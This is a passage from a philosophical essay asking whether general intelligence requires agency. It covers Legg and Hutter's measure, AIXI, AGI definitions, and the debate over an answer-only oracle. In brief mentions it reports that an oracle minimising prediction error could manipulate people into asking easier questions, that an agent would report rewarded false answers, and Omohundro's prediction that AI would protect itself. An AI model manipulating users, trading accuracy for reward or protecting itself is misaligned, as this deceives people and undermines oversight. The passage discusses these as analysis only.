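*The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* reviews research on people who do well in a doctor's office but badly in everyday life. A test has clear rules and a clear aim, whereas a person looking for a job has to decide what to look for, when to start and when to settle for what is available. Some patients can describe a sensible course of action but fail to carry it out, which suggests that much of the damage is to their ability to act rather than to their knowledge. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio found that E.V.R. could think of options and foresee consequences normally in hypothetical social situations.

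The restaurants are harder to explain this way, because E.V.R. got stuck choosing one, before he had a decision to act on. Damasio suggests that emotional reactions normally mark some options as good or bad, which stops people from comparing them endlessly. If he is right, E.V.R. lost something needed for thinking as well as acting, and his IQ score overstated how well he could think about open-ended problems.

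E.V.R.'s case supports the claim that general intelligence requires evaluating options. It doesn't show that a thinker must have goals of its own, because the standard for evaluating options could come from someone else. For example, a person who asks for a cheap fish restaurant near the station has already said what would make one choice better than another, so the adviser doesn't need to like fish. But many requests don't specify this, and an adviser who couldn't judge which differences mattered would be of little use.

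### Abilities from before the injury

All these people acquired their abilities as agents. The professor had spent decades choosing problems and working on them before he lost his initiative, and H.M. had left school and held a job before his operation. So they provide no evidence against the developmental reading. A child who had never shown any initiative would be a better test of it.

A defender of the constitutive reading can also say that the professor never stopped being an agent, because his injury left him able to pursue goals and he only needed someone to prompt him. This is plausible, but it makes the claim much weaker. If a person can be an agent while starting nothing and wanting almost nothing, then the agency that intelligence requires may be no more than the ability to carry out a task when asked.

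Cases like these probably can't separate intelligence from the small amount of agency needed to answer a question. Doctors measure intelligence by asking patients for answers, so a patient who couldn't choose any response wouldn't get a score, however much they still understood.

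## Definitions of intelligence that include goals, and those that do not

An examiner who gives a patient an IQ test assumes that the patient is trying to answer correctly. Someone defining intelligence for machines as well as people can't assume this, and has to decide whether intelligence includes having a goal. If it does, the claim that intelligence requires agency may be true by definition.

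### A score for every possible agent

The best-known mathematical definition comes from *Universal Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007). They collected definitions by psychologists and other experts and drew from them the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this idea into a formula.

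In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns sending signals. The environment goes first, sending an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how good the agent's situation is. The agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head. If they turn out to be heavily biased, guessing none or two may be better.

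An agent's score is the sum, over all environments, of

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **π** is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward in light of the same history.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
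- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- **Υ(π)**, the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns a high reward in only one fairly complex environment. A simple program that remembers which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, since it can learn something in almost every environment.

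No program can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence without providing a usable test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) discuss how to build one and describe the measure as non-anthropocentric. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects justifying the formula by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

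### Where the goal comes from

Legg and Hutter have the environment supply the reward because a tester can't explain a task to an arbitrary machine any more than to a dog, and so has to reward the behaviour that the task calls for. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but what earns reward differs between environments.

The measure therefore doesn't require independent goals. It doesn't require initiative either, because the environment always acts first. It requires a drive to keep existing only where continuing to exist brings reward.

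Legg and Hutter consider whether the reward belongs inside the agent, since the pain a person feels on touching something hot arises inside the person. But an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would have a third part, a goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. The goal would then be in a different component from the intelligence.

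They also allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. This is a poor reason to exclude a system that answers questions, because an examiner can check its answers and a customer can use them whether or not the system has an objective.

### The predictor inside AIXI

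The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that Hutter devised. No computer could run it, but its design is simple enough to divide into a part that predicts and a part that chooses.

The predicting part comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who worked out a general method of prediction in the 1960s. His predictor starts with every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them well. Its forecast is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

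Suppose the predictor is given the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8. One hypothesis is that the *k*th number is 2*k*, which makes the next number 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers but makes the next one 58. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down, its starting weight is lower by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Both hypotheses fit the data perfectly, so the ratio between their weights stays the same. If these are the only two hypotheses, the predictor assigns 10 a probability of almost 1.

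The choosing part then uses the forecasts:

next action = the action *a* with the highest expected total reward, given the history and *a*

For each possible action, AIXI works out which observations and rewards would probably follow, assuming that it will keep choosing well. Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show why it has to look ahead. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, so an agent that considers only the next reward never climbs, even though sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times as much as resting.

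The predictor could forecast all these rewards without preferring any of them, because it treats a reward like any other number. If an engineer changed "highest" to "lowest" in the rule above, AIXI would seek the lowest rewards using the same predictor. The predictor is general, since it can learn any pattern a program could produce, but it has no goals.

Solomonoff's original predictor only continues a sequence, whereas AIXI's must also forecast what would happen after actions it might never take. The example of the two lamps showed this difference between seeing and doing. Forecasting the result of an action is still different from choosing the action.

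Legg and Hutter make much the same division in a table. It pairs AIXI with their own measure, for environments that the agent can affect, and Solomonoff's method with the C-Test, for environments that it can only observe. In the C-Test, a formal intelligence test developed by José Hernández-Orallo, the only task is to find the pattern in a sequence, such as *a, a, z, c, y, e, x*, and continue it. The answer here is *g*, because every second letter moves two places forward in the alphabet while the others move one place back. Each sequence has a measured complexity, and researchers have given the test to people with reasonable results.

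Their main criticism of the C-Test is that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". That is true, but the dispute is over whether intelligence is the same thing as success in the real world. Their own survey suggests that a spectator could achieve a lot. They discuss a test in which a program compresses text, which it can do only as well as it can predict what comes next. They accept that a program extremely good at compressing dialogue could pass the Turing test.

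### Three environments

A miniature version of the measure shows how much of a score can come from prediction and how much from choosing actions. Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions one, two and three bits long, so that their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (Real descriptions would be far longer, and the rewards below are made up.)

In the first environment, the system answers questions and earns reward for correct answers. In the second, it repeatedly chooses between two levers on a slot machine, one of which pays more often. In the third, it has to walk out of a maze.

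| | Answering (1/2) | Slot machine (1/4) | Maze (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only predictor | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| Predictor with an action-choosing routine | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.825 |

The predictor's score is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.625. It answers every question correctly, but it doesn't choose its outputs for their reward, so it does no better than chance at pulling levers and never leaves the start of the maze. The agent is slightly worse at answering but gets a higher total because it does well in the other two environments.

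The third system is the same predictor with a short routine attached. The routine uses the predictor to forecast the reward for each possible action, then carries out the action with the highest forecast. This raises the score by 0.2, so the combined system scores higher than the agent. On Legg and Hutter's measure, then, a system without agency can have considerable intelligence, but adding agency increases it.

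The ranking depends on the weights. If the slot machine took five bits to describe and the maze six, the predictor would score about 0.516 and the agent about 0.491. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the programming language used to measure complexity can change the order of two agents, though they expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines. So how much agency adds to a score depends partly on the weight given to environments that call for action.

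### Added intelligence or an added use

By this definition, the routine added intelligence because the score went up. But the routine contains no information about levers or mazes. It would have no basis for choosing one action over another if it were attached to a predictor that assigned every outcome the same probability.

Half of the gain, 0.1, comes from the slot machine. The predictor could already identify the lever that pays more often, and the routine only compared two forecasts and pulled a lever. It seems more natural to say that the routine used the predictor's intelligence than that it added any.

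The maze, which accounts for the other 0.1, is harder to judge. A predictor may correctly predict where every turn leads without having found the way out. If the maze has 20 forks with two branches each, there are about a million routes to search. Similarly, anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict the board after any legal move, but finding a good move takes skill. If the routine searches for the way out of the maze, it contributes real thinking.

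The search could end in a printed route instead of a walk. If someone in the maze asked for directions, a system could supply them by doing the same planning without taking a step. The search discards routes that don't reach the exit, which a critic might call goal-directed, but this is just how it answers the question. A program that looks for the factors of 91 likewise discards 3 and 5 before it finds 7. So even if general intelligence requires planning, which is plausible, it doesn't follow that it requires choosing actions for their effects.

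### When answering becomes an action

Legg and Hutter's framework counts every output as an action, including an answer, but a system can act in this sense without being an agent that chooses actions for their expected outcomes. In their coin game, for example, a system guesses how many coins will land heads, and the guess has no effect on how they fall. One program could report the most probable number of heads, while another could predict which number would earn the reward and report that. As long as the game rewards accuracy, both programs give the same answers and get the same score.

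Now suppose the organisers start rewarding the guess "two" however the coins fall. The first program still reports one head, since that is the most probable result. The second program, which is an agent, switches to "two" and collects the reward every time, so its score is now higher. When false answers are rewarded, Legg and Hutter's measure rates the accurate program as less intelligent than the agent, even if the accurate program has correctly predicted that "two" would win.

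This is the clearest way in which Legg and Hutter's definition includes agency, but it covers only an agent's behaviour. They count as an "agent" any rule that turns a history into actions, even a program that prints the digits of a number whatever signals it receives. The definition also doesn't distinguish between a system that reasons and one that looks up its answers in an enormous table. A table that listed AIXI's response to every possible history would get the highest possible score, even though looking up an entry doesn't involve weighing outcomes. Their measure therefore can't show that a system must work internally like an agent to be intelligent.

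### Learning speed, human abilities and paid work

Whether the same systems count as intelligent can change under other definitions. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems have artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He compared the claim with several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found that it held under only one, which is based only on performance. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so other people might get different results, but he is right that the definitions measure different things.

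The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. If two people become equally good at reading Morse code, one after two hours of practice and the other after twenty, the first was more intelligent in this respect. Chollet's definition requires learning, which is one form of persistence, but it leaves open what the skills are, so a test based on it may or may not require agency. In the early versions of his ARC-AGI test, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and only has to give the grid that completes another pair. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so a system has to act to find out what the aim is.

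Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework (Morris et al., 2023) rates systems by performance, which is how well they do compared with skilled adults, and generality, which is the range of tasks they can do. A "Competent AGI" must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The framework rates autonomy on a separate scale and treats it as a matter of how people deploy a system. An organisation could therefore use a highly capable system with very little autonomy.

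The framework also assesses what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it, so the system doesn't need initiative. It must be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask a person for clarification. Asking comes close to initiative, but a system can do it by replying that the question is ambiguous.

The choice of tasks may still make agency necessary, even though the definition never mentions it. Morris and colleagues think some earlier proposals roughly match Competent AGI, including one by the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. If most of the tasks were like this, no system could qualify without agency.

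*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more specific list of tasks. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. Ten abilities each count for 10 per cent of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

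None of the ten abilities is autonomy, initiative or having goals. The list includes planning as a part of reasoning, but this means devising a sequence of actions to achieve a given goal, not carrying it out. Steve Omohundro, one of the authors, predicted that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves. This is consistent with leaving goals out of the definition, because he was predicting how intelligent systems will behave rather than defining intelligence.

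This definition gives more weight to memory than to initiative. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. H.M. would have lost most of those marks too, so he could have scored little more than 90 per cent even if he had been perfect at everything else. The professor who waited for questions might have lost marks because Hendrycks and colleagues include the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback, which closely resembles the card-sorting test the professor failed. They also expect a system to apply a person's stored preferences without a reminder. For example, it might have to use metric units in every later answer. The system needs to do this only as part of a reply.

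OpenAI's charter is the exception, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that answered every question better than any expert but needed a person to direct each step of a job would not qualify. The charter doesn't require the system to have its own goals, and the reference to work suggests that "autonomous" means operational autonomy. Even without that word, the definition would require a good deal of operational autonomy, because most jobs involve long stretches without supervision.

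The wording could have practical consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that in October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to have an independent panel of experts verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. If the panel used the definition in OpenAI's charter, it would have to reject an extremely intelligent system that only answered questions.

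| Definition | What counts | Can a system that only answers qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward earned across environments | It gets a score, but loses marks wherever action pays |
| C-Test | Completing sequences | Yes |
| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Yes, if the skills consist of answering |
| Morris and colleagues | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Depends on the tasks |
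| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | Yes, if it can also store new memories |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most paid work, with high autonomy | No |

The charter's wording makes agency part of general intelligence by definition, as does Jaeger's requirement that a generally intelligent system set its own goals. Under the C-Test, general intelligence does not require agency, because completing sequences does not. Hendrycks and colleagues leave agency off their list of ten abilities but do not rule out that it might be necessary. It could turn out that only an agent can reach 100 per cent, which would be a discovery about the ten abilities. A definition that already mentioned autonomy could not lead to this discovery, because it would assume the result.

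### Google DeepMind on whether AGI must be agentic

Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop from human-level AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would outperform large groups of experts at almost everything. The report uses Legg and Hutter's measure to explain what greater intelligence means, though not as a literal test. Yet near the end, under the heading "Does AGI have to be 'agentic'?", it states that high cognitive ability can in theory be separated from agency. Its example is an oracle that answers questions, perhaps at a superintelligent level, without pursuing goals of its own.

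Genewein and colleagues use a measure of intelligence based on reward, but this is consistent with their view that general intelligence can be separated from agency, because the measure applies to any system that produces outputs. Their working definition of AGI, roughly median human ability at most cognitive tasks, doesn't mention goals either. Their account of AIXI also supports the separation, as they cite research suggesting that its predictor could in principle do most of the difficult work. Training a very large model to predict text would then be a step towards a universal predictor, and developers could add planning and decision-making to turn it into a general agent. This is a theoretical argument about ideal systems, and Genewein and colleagues note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning and robust planning.

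They still expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents, because human oversight is slow and expensive and there is economic pressure to reduce it. This supports the practical reading but not the constitutive one.

They add, as a qualification, that an oracle, such as a language model that answers questions in a world that carries on afterwards, is an agent whose actions are text, although it has less control than other agents. If its goal is to minimise its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable, for instance by manipulating people into asking easier questions. Solomonoff's predictor has no such goal and so does not have this incentive. It calculates the probability of the next observation and would not alter that figure to make a later observation easier to predict.

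## An oracle that only answers, and the charge of anthropocentrism

An oracle, a system that only answers questions, is perhaps the simplest imaginary case of intelligence without initiative. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that language models already have general intelligence. They answered the objection that these models lack agency by comparing them to the Oracle of Delphi.

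Philosophers, scientists and writers replied within days. One of them, Will Conner, quoted the comment's passages on autonomy and the body in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The wording of both passages comes from his quotations.

### The argument from Delphi

Chen and colleagues informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It needs breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). In an article for the university, Erika Johnson reports that their definition doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like design or superhuman ability. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers: adequate conversation, then expert performance such as an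 olympiad gold medal, then revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best language models have reached the first two.

They concede that language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to set a task. But they deny that this counts against the models' intelligence. They give the example of an oracle, "a system that produces accurate answers only when queried", which they think would be intelligent. They add that humans having both intelligence and autonomy doesn't show that one requires the other, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of intelligence.

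The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. A system that answered questions accurately in every field, but only when asked, would be generally intelligent.
2. Such a system needs neither independent goals nor initiative.
3. Therefore general intelligence requires neither independent goals nor initiative.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people would dispute that a system could wait to be asked. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the oracle would be generally intelligent.

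The conclusion also leaves open whether intelligence requires agency in the basic sense of selecting actions for their expected outcomes. According to Herodotus, King Croesus of Lydia asked at Delphi whether he should attack Persia, and the priestess replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. If she chose those words so that she would be right whatever happened, she had agency, even though she had waited for his question. Intelligence might therefore require some agency even if it doesn't require initiative.

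In the passages Conner quotes, Chen and colleagues make the charge of anthropocentrism in reply to a different objection, that general intelligence needs a body. They say this demand reflects a bias that people seem to apply only to AI. People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for interacting with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning more widely, separating what intelligence requires from what evolution happened to give humans. On this view, people who demand autonomy are also mistaking a human trait for a requirement.

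Conner objects that Hawking had a body and was an autonomous agent. This limits what the example can show about agency, though it doesn't affect the point about movement. Hawking chose his own problems, and an alien that sends radio messages presumably has a reason to send them. Only the oracle is supposed to lack goals of its own.

### Forming goals in new situations

Conner thinks the comparison with Delphi offers almost no argument for the conclusion. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals in response to new situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. Anyone who believes this will deny that the oracle is generally intelligent, however accurate its answers.

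He also thinks the remarks about humans and moral responsibility don't answer the worry. They could explain why people might connect intelligence with autonomy. For example, people might hesitate to call a chatbot intelligent because they would hesitate to blame it for anything. But explaining how people could have made this connection by mistake doesn't show that it is a mistake.

He also objects that the alien example shifts from "general intelligence" to "intelligence", since an alien on the radio might be clever about astronomy and hopeless at everything else. Stipulating that the oracle can answer questions in every field addresses this objection, but not the requirement to form goals.

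The difficulty of meeting that requirement depends on which goals it covers. Suppose a gardener asks an oracle why her tomato plants are dying. To answer, it has to work out that it should distinguish a fungus from a lack of water, and that knowing the state of the lower leaves would help. It has then formed new sub-goals in an unfamiliar situation, without wanting the tomatoes to live. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, says that reasoning models already appear to do this, setting sub-goals and returning to them after a dead end.

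If the requirement includes having goals that nobody else set, current language models mostly fail it. Conner says they would then be incapable of general intelligence even in principle. The contributor to Leiter Reports gives a reason to doubt this: the lack of such goals may be a product choice. Companies want their models to behave predictably, but researchers have already experimented with agents that develop their own goals.

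Another commenter on Leiter Reports argues more fully that general intelligence requires goals of one's own, because in an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task and a system has to decide for itself what is worth doing. If it can't, somebody else has to choose which of its abilities to use, and the general intelligence belongs to that person. The commenter adds that the oracle at Delphi was never an example of intelligence without agency, because it supposedly had divine purposes and chose to wait for questions.

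This is a fair description of the myth, but Chen and colleagues can stipulate an oracle without divine purposes. The claim about who has the intelligence is less convincing. When a doctor diagnoses a rare disease, the patient has the goal of finding out what is wrong, but the doctor supplies the intelligence. Similarly, someone who types a one-sentence request and receives a proof they could never have found has contributed a goal but very little of the thinking.

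The commenter has a better point about situations in which nobody knows what to ask. Suppose a mine manager shows an oracle his plans and asks how to improve the ventilation. The plans also show that a tunnel is likely to flood, but the oracle doesn't mention it because he didn't ask about water. An engineer with initiative would have warned him. Failing to do so is a serious defect in an adviser, but it probably isn't a defect in the oracle's intelligence, because the oracle would have told him about the flood if he had asked what he was overlooking. Like the professor who sat silently through board meetings after his strokes, it could give a good answer but needed someone to ask.

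### Defining intelligence by human tasks

Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, accuses Chen and colleagues of inconsistency. They define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, yet call it anthropocentric to require a human ability such as controlling a body. Story allows that a disembodied alien might be intelligent, but says it would lack general intelligence as they define it, because it couldn't do some things humans do.

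They could reply that humans serve only as a measure of how much a system can do. James Watt measured steam engines in horsepower without requiring them to share a horse's other traits. Similarly, someone can compare a machine's range of abilities with a person's without requiring the machine to have human traits. For this reply to work, they need a way to tell which human abilities are part of what is being measured and which are incidental. The word "cognitive" is supposed to separate the two, since moving an arm is arguably not a cognitive task.

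The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, complains that Chen and colleagues never explain what "cognitive" means. If a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence, their definition is circular. He also says they have no criterion for how far something can differ from human intelligence and still count as intelligence. Without one, someone could claim that a stone is intelligent and dismiss every objection by saying that intelligence needn't resemble human intelligence.

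These gaps matter for agency because some human activities are hard to classify. Planning a journey to a given place is clearly a cognitive task, and an oracle can do it by printing a route. Deciding to take up the cello also takes thought, but it isn't a question whose answer an oracle could look for in the same way. If it counts as a cognitive task, an oracle can't do every cognitive task humans do. It might still do "almost all" of them, and so satisfy the definition, unless many other tasks also depend on having goals. We can't tell from the definition how many do.

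*Turing cycles* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, questions whether there is one thing to define. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. Someone who accepts this can still ask which abilities require agency, and the answer might differ between proving theorems and running a business.

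### A table of every conversation

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a different problem in the same discussion on Daily Nous. He says a big enough look-up table could handle any task that consists of typed questions and answers, but nobody would call the table intelligent. If he is right, accurate answers aren't enough for intelligence.

The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block asks the reader to imagine every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. They might keep that party's replies consistent by imagining how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. They then store these conversations in a machine.

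When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The person types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can keep giving sensible replies for an hour, whatever the person says. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

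The machine would be absurdly large. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. This gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If a system could in principle have the capacity to give sensible answers without being intelligent, then intelligence can't be just that capacity. It also matters how the system arrives at the answers.

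Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. But if Block is right, the argument from Delphi needs a correction. A system that "produces accurate answers only when queried" might be a look-up table, so Chen and colleagues can claim only that an oracle could be intelligent if it worked out its answers in a suitable way.

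That correction doesn't bring in goals or initiative. Block suggests that his machine lacks a certain richness of information processing, perhaps connected with general principles of learning and problem-solving. He also describes a robot that uses the same method to respond to everything it sees and hears, so that it behaves just as a person would in any situation. This robot would start conversations and look for a job, but its apparent initiative would come from the table, and it would be no more intelligent than the machine that only types.

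One explanation for why the robot isn't intelligent is that it doesn't work out what to do. A defender of agency could say instead that the robot isn't intelligent because it isn't really an agent, since it doesn't choose its actions for their expected outcomes. But the first explanation is simpler and also covers arithmetic. A person who multiplies 17 by 24 works out the answer, while a table that lists 408 as the product doesn't. She may do the multiplication because she wants to get the answer right, but she would still be working it out if she didn't care about the result.

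Maudlin thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which Block's argument doesn't show. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds about 10¹³ bits, so it can't store anything like 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. It has to generate most of its answers from something more general. This doesn't prove that it reasons, because Block also imagines smaller machines that combine some stored conversations with a bag of tricks. But Block also says that people could build a machine with its own intelligence by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems. We need evidence about how a given model works to decide whether it is such a machine.

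### Known mechanisms

Several critics think that people already know enough about how language models work to deny them intelligence. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues judge people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. He argues that people designed language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Since this already explains the models' behaviour, there is no need to suppose that they understand anything. To show that a system was generally intelligent, someone would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

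This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the activity of neurons, people would still be intelligent. A complete mechanical explanation can be an explanation of how something thinks. Vannacci also overstates what people know. Training rewards accurate prediction, but a model might predict the end of a proof by recalling it, by copying the style of similar proofs or by working it out. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, tells Johnson that people have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

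Feser compares AI to stage magic. A conjuror's tricks are still sleight of hand however good they become, and he thinks algorithms similarly only imitate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of words and not to their meaning. This is an argument against any machine intelligence, with or without goals. He says intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. That account doesn't include initiative or goals of one's own, so someone can agree with Feser about machines without thinking that intelligence requires either.

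In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that it is circular to judge language models by how intelligent their words seem, because engineers optimised them to produce such words. This is a good reason to distrust tests of conversational style, but a weaker one to distrust tests whose answers can be checked independently. Training a system to produce valid proofs doesn't make an invalid proof valid. Salvaggio comes closer than Feser to making agency part of intelligence. He tentatively describes intelligence as an inner state that includes "an impulse to produce and resolve doubt". An oracle would need to doubt its first answer to check it, but it could do this after someone had asked a question, and stop once it had answered.

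The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro thinks that people often admit a performance is impressive but dismiss it as imitation rather than evidence of intelligence. He calls this the mimicry trap and finds it in discussions of animals, language models and Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston whose poetry some readers refused to take as evidence of her ability. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious when someone says "mere imitation" without further argument. But Block's machine really would be an imitation, so each case still has to be examined.

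### Which demands are anthropocentric

People give different reasons for saying that general intelligence requires agency, and the charge of anthropocentrism applies to only some of those reasons.

| Basis of the demand | Example | Does the charge apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A thinker must start things unasked, because people do | Yes |
| Life | A thinker must maintain itself, because only then can anything matter to it | No, since a bacterium also maintains itself |
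| Task | A thinker must form goals, because it could not cope with new situations otherwise | Only if the choice of tasks is biased |

The charge of anthropocentrism applies most clearly to the human-based demand, because traits that occur together in humans needn't occur together elsewhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unlike those of people. A person who can prove difficult theorems can usually also decide how to spend a free day, but this is weak evidence that a machine with the first ability would have the second.

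*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two less obvious forms of the bias. One is to overlook a factor that prevents a model from showing an ability it has. Someone would make this mistake if they concluded that a model can't think of a good question just because its developers made it wait for the user to speak. The other is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem only because people solve it differently.

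Maudlin says that people attribute intelligence to others when they think the others are doing something "appropriately similar to what we do". This may seem to be the second mistake, but he denies that it is a bias. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully if many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, when judging whether a system is intelligent, it is relevant that a large team of engineers built it to produce human-like text. He would find the same behaviour more convincing in a silicon-based alien that had evolved.

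Whether his standard is anthropocentric depends on how similar "appropriately similar" has to be. Block imagines Martians who behave just like humans but process information differently, as two computers might if one reasoned directly in English and the other first translated English into a logical notation. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians were intelligent. But excluding a look-up table isn't chauvinism, because we can rule out one way of producing answers without insisting on the human way. Maudlin's evidence about fakes is therefore legitimate, but it concerns whether particular machines are intelligent and gives no reason to think that intelligence requires agency.

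The charge of anthropocentrism doesn't apply to the enactivists' demand, which is based on life, or to the version Conner considers plausible, which is based on a task. He suggests that coping with new situations requires new goals, and he would presumably say the same of a Martian, an octopus or a machine. The right reply is to show that a system could cope with new situations without goals of its own, as the oracle seems to do with the tomatoes. Pointing out that humans form goals doesn't answer him.

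A requirement to perform certain tasks can still be anthropocentric if the tasks are chosen based on human life. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues point out that an octopus can control eight arms independently, which no human can do. Nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, a person has to manage her money and feed herself, but an oracle has no money and doesn't eat. If it can give excellent advice about other people's affairs, it would be unfair to mark it down for not managing its own, since it has none.

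In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that the original standards for artificial general intelligence included reliable performance in unfamiliar situations and autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. They object that language models lack persistent goals and rely on people to formulate tasks and to check and correct the results. The need for checking and correction is plainly relevant to general intelligence, because a system that can't detect its own errors will give wrong answers. But any oracle relies on people to formulate its tasks, so counting this against language models assumes that an oracle would lack general intelligence.

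The history gives limited support to that assumption. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter, whose measure rewards achieving goals, but those goals come from the environment. They also argue that AI proofs of open mathematical problems mostly recombine existing techniques. A paper quoted on Leiter Reports, about AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly supports this. It describes some of the problems as "low-hanging fruit" and lists four AI-assisted solutions that seemed new when announced but turned out to repeat earlier work. But this evidence doesn't show that a system would need goals of its own to find more original proofs.

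### Bias and intuition as evidence

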